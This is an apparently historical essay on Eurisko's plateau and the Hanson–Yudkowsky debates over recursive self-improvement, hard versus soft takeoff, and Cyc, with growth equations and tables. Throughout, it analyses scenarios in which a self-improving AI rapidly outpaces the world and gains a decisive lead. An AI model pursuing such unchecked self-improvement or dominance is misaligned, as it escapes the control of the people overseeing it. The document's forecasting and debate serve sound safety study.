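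To decide whether every learning machine must stall, Hall defined "universality" as a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He took the name from the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory. Neither speed nor the ability to build its own equal is enough to make a program universal. If a person built an AI exactly as intelligent as a person, both might still be unable to build something better.

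He also considered a theoretical objection. A system learns quickly only if it is biased toward certain kinds of answer, and a strong bias makes it miss other kinds. So a learner fast enough to be useful may always be too narrow to be universal.

On the other side, Hall pointed to evolution, which faces the same problem as AM. Each new structure enlarges the space of possible next steps, so evolution "should have run out of steam, like AM, with unicellular life". It did not, so Hall inferred that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable as complexity grows. He quoted McCarthy's remark that genes somehow allow small changes to produce many interesting animals. That property is very close to what Lenat wanted from a representation in 1983, and to Haase's demand that a program's concepts stay usable through every generation.

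Hall found science the most persuasive case. An individual scientist forgets, gets set in his ways and dies, but the scientific community seems able to learn without limit. Its members have different biases, so someone eventually has the right one for a given problem. Hall concluded that universality is possible, since the scientific community has it. His evidence doesn't establish this, because a few centuries of growth can't rule out a ceiling that science has not reached, and part of that growth came from more scientists and better instruments.

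### Where each put the threshold

Hall suspected that the average person falls just short of universality and that reaching it takes the ability of a research scientist. He estimated that roughly the top 1% of people have this ability, though he admitted that IQ tests do not measure innovation. For self-improvement to compound without limit, a community of AI systems would have to reach that level, so he expected a slower takeoff than others had imagined. He also noted that a human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers and that early versions would be full of bugs.

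Yudkowsky also believed in a threshold. In *Re: making microsingularities* (2001), he wrote that an AI past a certain level "flashes off to superintelligence", and he thought it silly to expect one to reach human level and stay there for fifty years. But he was willing to suppose that the process could start well below human level, in a single system.

| | What self-improving AI lacked | How to supply it |
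|---|---|---|
| Lenat, by 1987 | A vast stock of everyday knowledge | Enter it by hand until the program can read |
| Yudkowsky, 2001–2002 | Subsystems that work together, especially for forming concepts | Design crude versions of all of them at once |
| Hall, 2007 | A way to keep learning as complexity grows | Build a community of research-level AIs, or discover a simpler mechanism |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hall thought more facts would have kept Eurisko going, but they disagreed about whether one mechanism could be enough. Hall suggested that humans outcompeted Neanderthals because they had a single general-purpose ability to learn. He hoped to find something more elegant than a community of minds, a hope Yudkowsky would have called physics envy.

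Eurisko fell so far short of both thresholds that its plateau isn't evidence for one over the other. Hall's forecast of a slower takeoff is also hard to reconcile with his own figures. He expected that, ten years after the first human-level AI, a computer of the same cost would run one a thousand times faster than a person. One machine could then do the work of a thousand researchers, so the need for a community might delay takeoff by only about a decade. However, copies of one AI would share its biases, and Hall's argument from science depends on a community whose members think differently. If a single company could make the copies different enough, it could own the entire community, and the takeoff could still be local.

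## November and December 2008: Eurisko's plateau in the takeoff debate

The argument about Eurisko resumed in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, ten years after the exchange on the Extropians list. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky began a list of reasons to expect a self-improving AI to grow in jumps. The finished list included cascades, in which one development opens the way to another; cycles, in which a process's output becomes its input on the next round; insight; recursion; and "magic", his word for feats that nobody could have imagined beforehand. Eurisko was an awkward example of recursion because it was more recursive than anything before it but had still stopped improving.

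Yudkowsky used the Chicago nuclear pile to explain how a regular cycle can produce a jump. The physicist Enrico Fermi had his team pull out a control rod a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept rising. A very small change had taken k, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, from just below 1 to just above it. Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI inexact, because a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. But he thought that, at a broad enough scale, one could still ask what the program's average k was.

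### The compiler and the mouse

In his next post on the subject, Yudkowsky compared Eurisko with an optimizing compiler that runs on its own code. An ordinary compiler gets only one boost in speed this way. It makes programs faster without changing what they do, so the faster compiler produces the same output as the old one. He then imagined a compiler that runs out of time before trying every possible speed-up, so that a faster version can try more of them and find a few more that work. This compiler is 20% faster after one run, 24% after two and 24.8% after three, approaching a limit of 25%.

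More generally, if the first gain is g and each gain is k times the one before, the total after n rounds is

g + gk + gk² + … + gkⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

When k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches g / (1 − k). Otherwise the total grows without limit. (When k is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, but every round adds g.) This table gives the compiler's speed as a multiple of its original speed, assuming a first gain of 20%. Only the first value of k comes from Yudkowsky's example.

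| k | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.248 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 2.30 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 3 | 11 | None |
| 1.1 | 1.66 | 4.19 | 234 | None |

After three rounds, it would be hard to tell a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.1 in any real program.

Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not take over the world, since his team built tools for building better tools. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make someone 10% better at certain problems, but people still have to do most of the work because a mouse doesn't design better mice. He said the result would have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted that a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one without a computer in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only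 gains that people could reinvest in making better tools, not gains in office work.

This reply makes k more precise. Suppose a toolmaker spends a tenth of her time typing and learns to type twice as fast. She now gets only about 5% more toolmaking done, and only that 5% matters for k. By this standard, most of what Eurisko learned about Traveller does not count, however well its fleets did. A few of its rules were general enough to count. For instance, Yudkowsky noted that Eurisko started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. That advice could apply to heuristics as well as to ships.

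### Which level Eurisko changed

Yudkowsky also sorted the causes of any achievement into five levels. (These differ from the five levels in his 2002 paper, which were all parts of one mind.) A change at a higher level has larger effects because those effects pass down to everything below. The last column of the table shows how his definitions apply to Lenat's description of Eurisko.

| Level | In the human case | In Eurisko |
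|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Lenat and his group |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, which introspection can't reach | The main loop and the code that ran the heuristics |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to discover things, such as science | Heuristics for making and judging heuristics |
| Knowledge | How gravity works, or how much weight steel can support | Rules for designing fleets and circuits |
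| Object | Building a particular bridge | Designing a particular fleet |

Almost all of Eurisko's useful changes to itself were at the level of metaknowledge. It tried to rewrite its main loop and failed. Its few successful swaps of one Lisp equality test for another were changes at the cognitive level, but they made the code faster without changing how it reasoned. The new slots are harder to classify because they changed how it stored knowledge.

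Yudkowsky called Eurisko "a cycle more closed than anything that had ever existed in this universe". But he based his forecast on a stronger kind of recursion, in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, work that natural selection did for humans. He insisted that inventing science is not the same as rewriting your neural circuitry. By that distinction, Eurisko was mostly doing something like improving its scientific method. He allowed that knowledge and algorithms are harder to separate in an AI. Eurisko's heuristics also determined much of how it reasoned, so someone could reasonably class them as cognitive algorithms.

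If the heuristics were metaknowledge, Eurisko's plateau can be compared with the growth of human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that human knowledge had built on itself with k above 1 for thousands of years while the brain stayed roughly the same. Eurisko's metaknowledge also built on itself while the cognitive level beneath it stayed fixed, but the process died out. This suggests that the underlying cognitive level matters a great deal, as Yudkowsky believed. He complained that people overlook the power of the brain's algorithms because they can't see them at work. But human scientists also had senses, instruments and one another, and each had far more knowledge than Eurisko, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to the brain's design.

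### Insight as the missing ingredient

Yudkowsky attributed the plateau to a lack of insight. He argued that blind changes and simple rules are slow ways to search an enormous number of possible programs, and that eventually even Lenat's pruning couldn't keep Eurisko improving. In his December posts he added that such a program has a limited number of opportunities at each level and stops improving once it has used them up.

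He illustrated the difference that insight makes with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, because it solves some of their problems, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would give them no further advantage, so they never evolve it. A creature that understood addition would have had all of these abilities at once. Eurisko's progress in mathematics looks rather similar, since it found eleven valuable heuristics in 500 hours and none of them made the rest unnecessary.

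The best evidence for the diagnosis is Lenat's own work on how Eurisko represented its heuristics. Yudkowsky mentioned that most of the conceptual effort in creating Eurisko went into representing heuristics so that they could modify themselves without breaking. Lenat's idea of dividing them into small slots was an insight in exactly Yudkowsky's sense, because one general idea made a very wide range of edits easier. Eurisko itself never produced an insight of that size.

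However, this diagnosis comes close to being true by definition. If an insight is whatever makes many problems much easier to solve, then any program that stops finding improvements must have lacked the insight that would have made them easy to find. To test the claim, someone would have to say in advance which insight was missing, add it, and see whether the program began finding improvements again. Yudkowsky did not name the insight Eurisko lacked. Hanson preferred Lenat's explanation, that the program knew too little, and complained that Yudkowsky had not said why that explanation was wrong.

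Hanson also thought that insights vary enormously in scope, probably with many small ones and a few large ones. Eurisko had small ones. After bad results with H13, it wrote a rule against replacing "and" in the conditions of heuristics, which covered many possible edits. It would therefore be more accurate to say that Eurisko's insights were too narrow, though this leaves open how broad they would have had to be.

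Insight seems less essential in Yudkowsky's forecasts than in his diagnosis of Eurisko. Of the paths he considered possible, the one that worried him most starts with programmers who have little or no fundamental insight into intelligence. They build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster, and its speed at first makes up for the missing insight. Its k goes above 1, it improves until it matches a very smart human, and only then does it gain insight into how it works. He also thought that more computing power could push a slowly improving AI over the threshold, as more uranium does for a nuclear pile, though he didn't expect it to help a merely stupid one. If so, Eurisko may have stalled partly because it ran on 1981 computers.

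### The argument that recursion must flatline or explode

On 1 December, Yudkowsky turned from Eurisko to AI in general. He began with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you receive $30 in three years, and your total grows along a straight line. If you use every payment to buy more bonds, it grows exponentially. In the first case the total is y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. In the second, the rate of growth depends on what you already have:

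dy/dt = m·y

He then argued from the history of brain evolution and of human technology. Under roughly constant selection pressure, brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so evolution did not seem to need ever larger increases to get the same improvement. Then brains stayed roughly constant while the things people made with their knowledge grew exponentially or faster. A self-improving AI would connect the two processes, because it would use what it produced to redesign its own mind.

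Yudkowsky therefore predicted that recursive self-improvement should either flatline or FOOM. He expected a smooth takeoff at a human pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". Eurisko was his example of the flatline.

Hanson thought a fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show that natural selection had not hit diminishing returns. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether anyone had studied the question. But he thought the comparison was good enough for his purpose, because human brains had clearly not needed a thousand times as much selection as chimpanzee brains.

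### Testing it with a simple equation

The bond equation has feedback of one particular strength. We can vary the strength by raising y to a power p:

dy/dt = yᵖ, with y = 1 when t = 0

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined equations of this kind and showed what is wrong with treating them as the only possibilities. For three values of p the solutions are

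- p = 0.5: y = (1 + t/2)²
- p = 1: y = eᵗ
- p = 1.5: y = 1 / (1 − t/2)²

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | Not defined |

The last column shows the kind of explosion Yudkowsky described, since y passes every finite level before t = 2. But none of the columns levels off. With p = 0.5, growth slows relative to the level already reached, but it never stops: y takes 2 units of time to go from 1 to 4, another 4 to reach 16 and another 8 to reach 64. A negative p makes growth slower still, but doesn't stop it. A plateau like Eurisko's requires a different equation, in which the rate of growth falls to zero at some finite level. So this family of equations doesn't support the claim that recursion must either stop or explode.

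It also doesn't define how long a unit of time is. If a unit is an hour, the slowest of the three systems becomes 36 times as capable in ten hours, which most people would call a FOOM. If a unit is a century, even the fastest leaves people two hundred years to prepare.

### Why the middle looks so narrow

Only one value of p gives exponential growth, and only one constant value of k gives the same gain every round, but a k that changes can give many other results. The middle case is therefore less of a coincidence than it looks. Suppose that a program's nth gain is 20% divided by n, so that its gains are 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on. (These gains, like the compiler's, are percentages of the original speed.) Each gain is smaller than the last, so k is always below 1, but the total has no limit. The program is 1.59 times as fast as at the start after 10 rounds, 1.90 times after 50 and 2.50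 times after 1,000. A k below 1 guarantees a plateau only if it stays at least a fixed distance below 1, and here it rises toward 1.

The middle case also covers a wider range of p if growth only has to be roughly exponential for a while. At t = 10, the equation gives about 13,800 with p = 0.99 and about 37,600 with p = 1.01. An observer might describe both as exponential over that period, even though only the second ever becomes infinite, at t = 100.

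Something may also push k back toward 1 whenever it moves away. The operators of a nuclear reactor do this with control rods. A company might do it less deliberately, by adding staff and computers when its AI's progress slows and spending the money elsewhere when progress is easy. Yudkowsky conceded that progress might look exponential over a short enough period, even within one mind, because investment shifts to wherever the returns are best. But he doubted that people would have time to react. Neutron output in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double with k at 1.0006, and he pointed out that in some arrangements of nuclear material it can double in a tenth of a second at the same k.

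The length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, therefore matters as much as k. Designing and training a new AI system takes a while, so AI abilities grow in steps. Ord proved that stepwise growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of the steps approaches zero quickly enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. If the steps can't get shorter than some minimum, and each one multiplies ability by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a fast exponential. The process could then naturally end up in Yudkowsky's narrow middle case, at least until it reaches some ceiling. Progress could still be fast. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

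As he had in 1998, Yudkowsky warned that his equations did not describe a real self-improving AI. The next day he added that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because real progress would have many jumps and bottlenecks, which recursion would amplify. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* asked whether he should therefore say "I don't know what will happen", and whether he could still justify calling the keyhole unlikely.

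The commenter had a point, because calling the keyhole narrow requires some way of weighing the possible curves against one another, and that is a quantitative judgment even without a stated number. Economists similarly call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because it needs p to be exactly 1. Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on assuming an equation of this form. Under another formula, such as y·log(y), growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity in a finite time.

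In a comment, Yudkowsky restated his claim as a prediction that an AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". It would be either so slow that people would consider it stuck or so fast that they would consider it a FOOM. He counted an AI as flatlined if it needed another fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. This version still depends on an assumed range of possible speeds, though not on the shape of the curve. Suppose an AI's doubling time could be anything from one second to a million years, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it falls between a month and ten years is then about 15%. These limits are invented, and narrower ones would increase the chance. People are also likely to abandon an approach that would take a million years and put more resources into one that would take fifty, so the speeds we see won't be a random sample.

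### Hanson's demand for familiar cases

Hanson made a similar objection with an imaginary business plan. A company studies many models of demand for its product and finds two classes, a slow one in which it loses most of its million-dollar investment and a fast one in which it soon earns billions. It concludes that the investment is worthwhile even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance of being right. Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. We learn little about how often explosive growth happens by counting the models that produce it.

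Yudkowsky replied that some companies do succeed on that scale, so no universal law can rule it out. He blamed much of the diminishing returns in human economies on bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, and saw no reason for a single mind to have these problems. Hanson repeated his point from 1998 that people take the easiest gains first, which he considered a more basic cause. This cause also applies to a single mind, and it fairly describes Eurisko.

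They also disagreed about whether recursion was new. Hanson argued that many important innovations had widened the range of things people could usefully change, and that each addition made the others easier to improve. Better transport, for example, lets people trade over longer distances. Larger markets then support more specialized work, including work that improves transport further. He asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. In his view, such loops had rarely increased the overall growth rate, although he thought it had jumped suddenly three times in human history and might do so again.

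Yudkowsky answered that his loop ran from the end of the chain back to the design of the process near its start, so that minds would make minds. This differs in kind from the transport loop, since better roads don't change the design of the engineers' brains. But that difference doesn't determine k. A loop through the mind's own design could easily have a lower k than the loop through transport, and in Eurisko's case it apparently did.

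In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson turned his doubts into a general rule. He argued that because new abstractions are easy to invent, we should test whether they are useful on familiar cases, where we know a lot, before applying them to the distant future. In one of his examples, someone with a theory of how Newton or Einstein made great leaps should check whether it also explains the more ordinary insights that people have all the time.

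Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used this rule to predict the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. In a further post, Yudkowsky pointed out that several abstractions may fit the same data, so passing a test on familiar cases is not enough. Moore's Law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, could be a fact about the passage of time, about rising investment, or about how much thinking researchers do. These descriptions all fit the past but lead to different forecasts for a world in which the researchers themselves run on the latest chips.

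Eurisko has the same problem. It is one of the few familiar cases for testing ideas about recursion, but five explanations fit its halt about equally well: a lack of insight, a lack of knowledge, a poor representation, slow hardware and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. All of these would lower k, but they imply different ways to raise it.

### From one plateau to a threshold

Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens once k exceeds 1. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* asked where that point was, and whether an AI would need more intelligence than one AI researcher or than all of them together. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI theory, meaning it could rewrite a standard AI textbook as well as its own code, though he thought the process might start from something more primitive. Eurisko, which could not repair its own main loop, was far below this level.

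Measuring plateaus below a threshold can sometimes show where the threshold is. When a few stray neutrons enter a pile with k below 1, the radiation settles at a level proportional to 1 / (1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Physicists who measure several of these levels as they add uranium can work out roughly when k will reach 1. Someone could try the same with self-improving programs by building a series, each a little more capable than the last, and measuring how much each one improves before it stops. Total gains that kept rising in this way would be evidence of a threshold ahead. Eurisko gives us only one plateau, and Lenat didn't measure its height.

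Even a program that crossed the threshold might not improve much further. In another post from that December, Yudkowsky predicted that once an AI could improve itself, cascades of improvement would carry it close to the limits of its hardware. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* objected that self-improvement need not set off a cascade. Ord lists limitations built into the starting AI among the things that could end an intelligence explosion early. He also shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth that is too slow at one stage can speed up later. He still counts such returns as limited evidence, so Eurisko's plateau slightly lowers the odds of an explosion from similar programs. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky presented the returns on reinvesting intelligence as a set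 of open questions.

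## 2008–2013: Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc, content and architecture

When Hanson asked what was wrong with Lenat's explanation of Eurisko's halt, Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier blog posts. Hanson took their main points to be that probability theory works better than the clumsy logics AI researchers had favoured, that a mind should be able to derive specific facts from general principles, and that words rely on a lot of hidden machinery in the brain. He doubted that anyone at Cyc would disagree. Hanson defended Lenat's project in the post *I Heart Cyc* on 1 December 2008, the same day Yudkowsky argued that recursion must flatline or FOOM.

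### From Lenat's lesson to a slower takeoff

Hanson started from Yudkowsky's praise of Eurisko, which he thought gave Yudkowsky a reason to take seriously Lenat's diagnosis that knowledge is the bottleneck. If Lenat was right, architecture is overrated, and one team is less likely to find a better architecture and suddenly leave everyone else behind.

Hanson knew that critics often complained that Cyc's language was too close to formal logic, that the system answered questions but didn't act, and that its owners kept most of it private. He thought any project that large would attract complaints, and that none of Lenat's choices was obviously a serious mistake. But he didn't expect Cyc to lead to human-level AI soon, because it seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense. He also saw little danger in a system that could only draw conclusions and ask questions, however much it knew.

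Lenat may have been right that Eurisko stalled for lack of knowledge, but his opinion adds little to the reasons he gave for it. He knew better than anyone what Eurisko did, but he never tested what would have kept it going, and lack of knowledge was not his first explanation. By 2008 he had also spent 24 years on Cyc, which was based on the assumption that lack of knowledge was the problem.

The step from content to architecture also needs care, because a better design might let a system learn more from what it already knows. In the simple model of Cyc's growth, a system with K assertions learns rK new ones a year. Lenat planned to raise K by hand, whereas r depends partly on the system's design. If the system learns continuously and nobody adds anything by hand, after t years it has

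K × e^(rt)

assertions, where e is about 2.718. With r at 0.1, its knowledge grows about 2.7-fold in ten years. Doubling K at the start doubles the final amount, but doubling r makes the growth 7.4-fold. So a shortage of knowledge can be the immediate obstacle even if design matters more in the long run. But if r itself rises once K passes a threshold, as Lenat expected, hand entry would raise both.

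### The random-symbol test

Yudkowsky called nearly everything in Cyc "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI program with random symbols to see what it could still do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well. He thought Cyc might still count and check simple sets of axioms, but would have no knowledge of the real world. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon, as long as it kept its architecture.

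In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), Yudkowsky credited the test to Drew McDermott, who later reviewed the book on Cyc. A programmer might record that happiness is a state of mind like this:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

McDermott advised replacing a key term with a "gensym", an arbitrary symbol such as G1073, and seeing whether the program was still impressive. IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) looks much less profound. Yudkowsky replaced every name. G1071(G1072, G1073) could then be about happiness, hamburgers or apples, and the missing names "don't grow back".

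Cyc could still make its inference about Fred's lunch after this renaming. If "Lunch" became G1 and "Eating" became G2 everywhere, and so on, the same rules would apply, and Cyc would conclude that G8 was not G4 during G7. But its users, who had been connecting the symbols to real lunches and sleeping people themselves, would have no idea that this meant Fred was not asleep.

Hanson objected that conversation is a form of action, and that people would fail the test too, since they couldn't converse if someone replaced every word they spoke or heard with a random symbol. He granted that conversation is a limited ability and that other kinds of action add a lot to what one knows.

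The result of the test depends on where the tester replaces the names. If a dictionary translated between the random symbols and English at Cyc's input and output, Cyc would answer questions just as before. Deep Blue needs a similar translation, because nobody could play against it if it gave its moves in an unknown code. However, a person whose speech was scrambled could still recognize an apple and eat it, which Cyc could not do whatever its symbols were called. The test is good for finding out how much of a program's apparent meaning its readers supply, but it doesn't show that Cyc's assertions would be useless to a better program that could already see and act.

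Yudkowsky then compared Cyc with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA and have brains much like ours. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He considered a chimpanzee's architecture far more sophisticated than Cyc's, so he thought it absurd to say Cyc knew such things. Hanson answered that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't learn. He wanted researchers to pursue whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and said nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the right place to start.

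### How much content an insight can replace

*Artificial Addition* (2007), another post on Yudkowsky's list, describes a world in which people add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators look up sums that experts have typed in, such as Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen, and give an error for "two hundred plus two hundred".

An addition table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and one for numbers up to a million has about a trillion. Someone who understands carrying needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a short procedure, so this one insight makes nearly all the content unnecessary.

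The researchers in the parable propose entering more facts, letting the machine read the Web, waiting for faster computers, or training neural networks without understanding how the networks add. Yudkowsky presented these as ways to avoid the real problem, that nobody understood addition. In 2023 an admirer of the essay conceded, in *The world where LLMs are possible*, that it had not aged well. A commenter on that post thought the essay's point had been about understanding, not about what people could build.

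Arithmetic suits Yudkowsky's argument especially well because every sum follows from a few rules, but much of common sense doesn't follow from rules in this way. His test of whether you know something was whether you could regenerate the knowledge if you lost it. He thought he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again, for instance. But in a 2011 discussion of the essay, *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, a reader pointed out that nobody could derive a person's given name without outside information. The same is true of Yudkowsky's example about Paris, since no general principle makes it the capital of France.

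He gave a more realistic example. If your burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but a burglar becomes much less likely if you learn that there was also a small earthquake. AI researchers had devised dozens of special logics to handle such cases. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, handled them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events influence one another, with probabilities attached. Suppose, using invented figures, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently of each other. Either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. When the alarm goes off, the chance that there was a burglary is about 50%. If you then learn that there was an earthquake, that fully explains the alarm, and the chance of a burglary falls back to 0.1%.

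Pearl's method replaces a patchwork of rules and makes each piece of content more useful, but somebody still has to gather that content, such as how often burglaries happen and what sets off alarms.

*Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) raises a harder problem for Cyc. In its opening story, a spaceship captain pries a lever off a captured alien ship that can pass through asteroids, expecting the lever to work on his own ship. Yudkowsky compared the lever to the word "apple" in the statement (apple is-a fruit), which lacks the stored images of apples and the programs for handling them that the word activates in a person. He argued that learning also depends on built-in machinery, so a lizard sent to college would not learn what a person does.

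But people learn most of what they know about how apples look, feel and taste. That knowledge is content by the usual definition, although Cyc had no way to store it. So Yudkowsky's example supports the case for both a better architecture and much more content.

### Cities and cars

In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson compared minds to cities to explain his doubts about a breakthrough in design. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. The city's layout dates largely from older technology, and nobody understands in depth why it works so well. One could therefore imagine a group that discovers the mathematical theory of cities, builds a far better city, attracts everybody to it, and spends the profits on further improvements until it can conquer the world.

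Hanson said nobody worries about this, because cities work well mostly by getting lots of details right. He thought the parts of a mind, like those of a city, depend on one another in complicated ways, so nobody could know enough to redesign a mind from scratch.

In a live debate the next year, Hanson asked the audience to imagine a city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes than New York, and predicted that few people would move there. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function, than like a city "that's all over the place".

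People live in New York because other people do, so the desert city might stay empty even if its design were excellent. Knowledge is easier to transfer, since an AI can copy a library without anyone having to move. Hanson's point about interdependent parts is stronger, and Eurisko's failed edits to its own code support it. But Lenat's slots made Eurisko's heuristics much safer to edit, so changing the design can also reduce that problem.

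### The six reasons of 2011

The debate took place in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs, and Hanson argued that they would not. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

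Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as important as Pearl's work on causality, and was sure it needed more than one and fewer than a thousand. One of his reasons was that human DNA amounts to about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it probably junk, so the brain's design can't be very complicated compared with a program like Windows Vista. Hanson could accept this argument, because the size of the genome limits how complicated the inborn design can be but not how much an adult has learned. Hanson did allow that a head like Yudkowsky's could be vastly more powerful if it held more. But if the improvement came in a million little pieces, he would call it content, even if Yudkowsky called it something else.

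Hanson listed Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting powerful new insights, with his own replies, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011).

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | People with different talents may marry each other, or brains may differ in some chemical resource; there is little reason to think clever people have a special design |
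| Human reasoning has many specific faults | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the faults may do little harm in ordinary choices |
| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees | Language let humans accumulate culture, which chimpanzees couldn't copy or complement |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Neither can people with low IQs, who have no known difference in design; most animals also refuse to take orders |
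| The invention of science sped up many different fields | Science needed enough people in communication, not a new kind of brain |
| Researchers on general AI focus on architecture and share little content | Most other AI researchers collect small insights, and academia discourages large projects that integrate content |

The third reason is the most important because it concerns a real takeover by one species. Hanson's reply still leaves a role for design, since some change presumably made human language possible. He allowed that this might have been a change in architecture, but argued that a machine that knew almost nothing would need many more such advantages to overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough, but neither had a way to count the undiscovered insights.

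Hanson gave five reasons of his own. First, he argued, most innovation comes in small pieces. Second, the great jumps in human growth seem to have come from better ways to spread innovations. Third, older AI researchers say that new architectures usually rearrange old ones. Fourth, Lenat had learned from Eurisko that content was the obstacle. Fifth, recent AI successes owed more to cheaper hardware and to combining many small contributions than to new designs. His example was Watson, an IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Only the fourth reason depends on Eurisko, so Hanson's forecast could be right even if Lenat's diagnosis was wrong.

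In 2013 Hanson put more weight on economic history. He wrote that dozens of factors in growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but only the arrival of humans, farming and industry had caused the sudden jumps he had described in 2008. He took this as a weak reason to doubt that one more factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, would cause another. But farming and industry provide little evidence about redesigning minds because, as Yudkowsky had said in the debate, all the competitors we have ever taken seriously have had essentially the same mental architecture.

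### How content could still arrive suddenly

Hanson asked how a basement machine that knew hardly anything could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. As an invented example, say the machine starts with a millionth of the world's knowledge and has twenty days to catch up. Since a million is about 2²⁰, its knowledge would have to double every day, even if the rest of the world learned nothing.

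Daily doublings would be an extraordinary pace for a machine that had to discover everything by itself, but Yudkowsky expected it to take what it needed from the Internet. He also imagined hardware that could do the brain's work a million times faster, so that a year of thought took 31 seconds. (He said the time since Socrates would take about eight hours, but at that speed it would take about 21.) That pace is easier to imagine for a machine that reads this fast. But once it had read everything, its progress would depend on how much it could work out by thought alone and how much required slow experiments.

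Yudkowsky told Hanson that "it's not enough to say you need content" and that the argument also required there to be no "master trick" for learning or producing it. His example was science, a core method that people applied to both chemistry and biology before developing special skills in each. Hanson pointed to studies of innovation that found, for instance, that locomotives improved through many little steps. Yudkowsky expected small steps too, but only after an AI had made its first large improvements to itself.

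Hanson himself described a way for content to arrive all at once. He thought that what people know would most likely get into computers through emulation, which is scanning a brain and running a detailed software model of it. An almost correct model would be useless, but a working one would have everything the person knew. He compared this to an alien signal that is only noise until someone cracks the code. If computing was already cheap by then, which he considered relatively unlikely, the first team to succeed could run many fast copies and might gain a dangerous lead. In this scenario, the takeoff is sudden because content matters so much and somebody finds a quick way to transfer it.

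The inference to a shared takeoff has a similar gap. Hanson expected innovations to leak between teams, so that no team would get far ahead. An audience member suggested that one key idea might leak more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge. Hanson replied that when each team has thirty insights the others lack, none has much of an overall lead. His reply works if the teams have similar amounts of knowledge, but not if one has a huge private store. Yudkowsky observed that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of one another's content, which counts against Hanson's earlier expectation that serious projects would import Cyc's content.

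### Cyc's failure as evidence

Near the end of the debate, Hanson repeated Lenat's explanation of Eurisko. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc didn't seem to work even as well as Eurisko, and called this "an iota of evidence" against the explanation. He said Lenat had put in lots of knowledge, and Cyc was supposed to "go foom" but hadn't. Hanson said it had never been clear how much knowledge was enough. Yudkowsky conceded that the claim wasn't quite unfalsifiable, but said it had become "incrementally more and more falsified".

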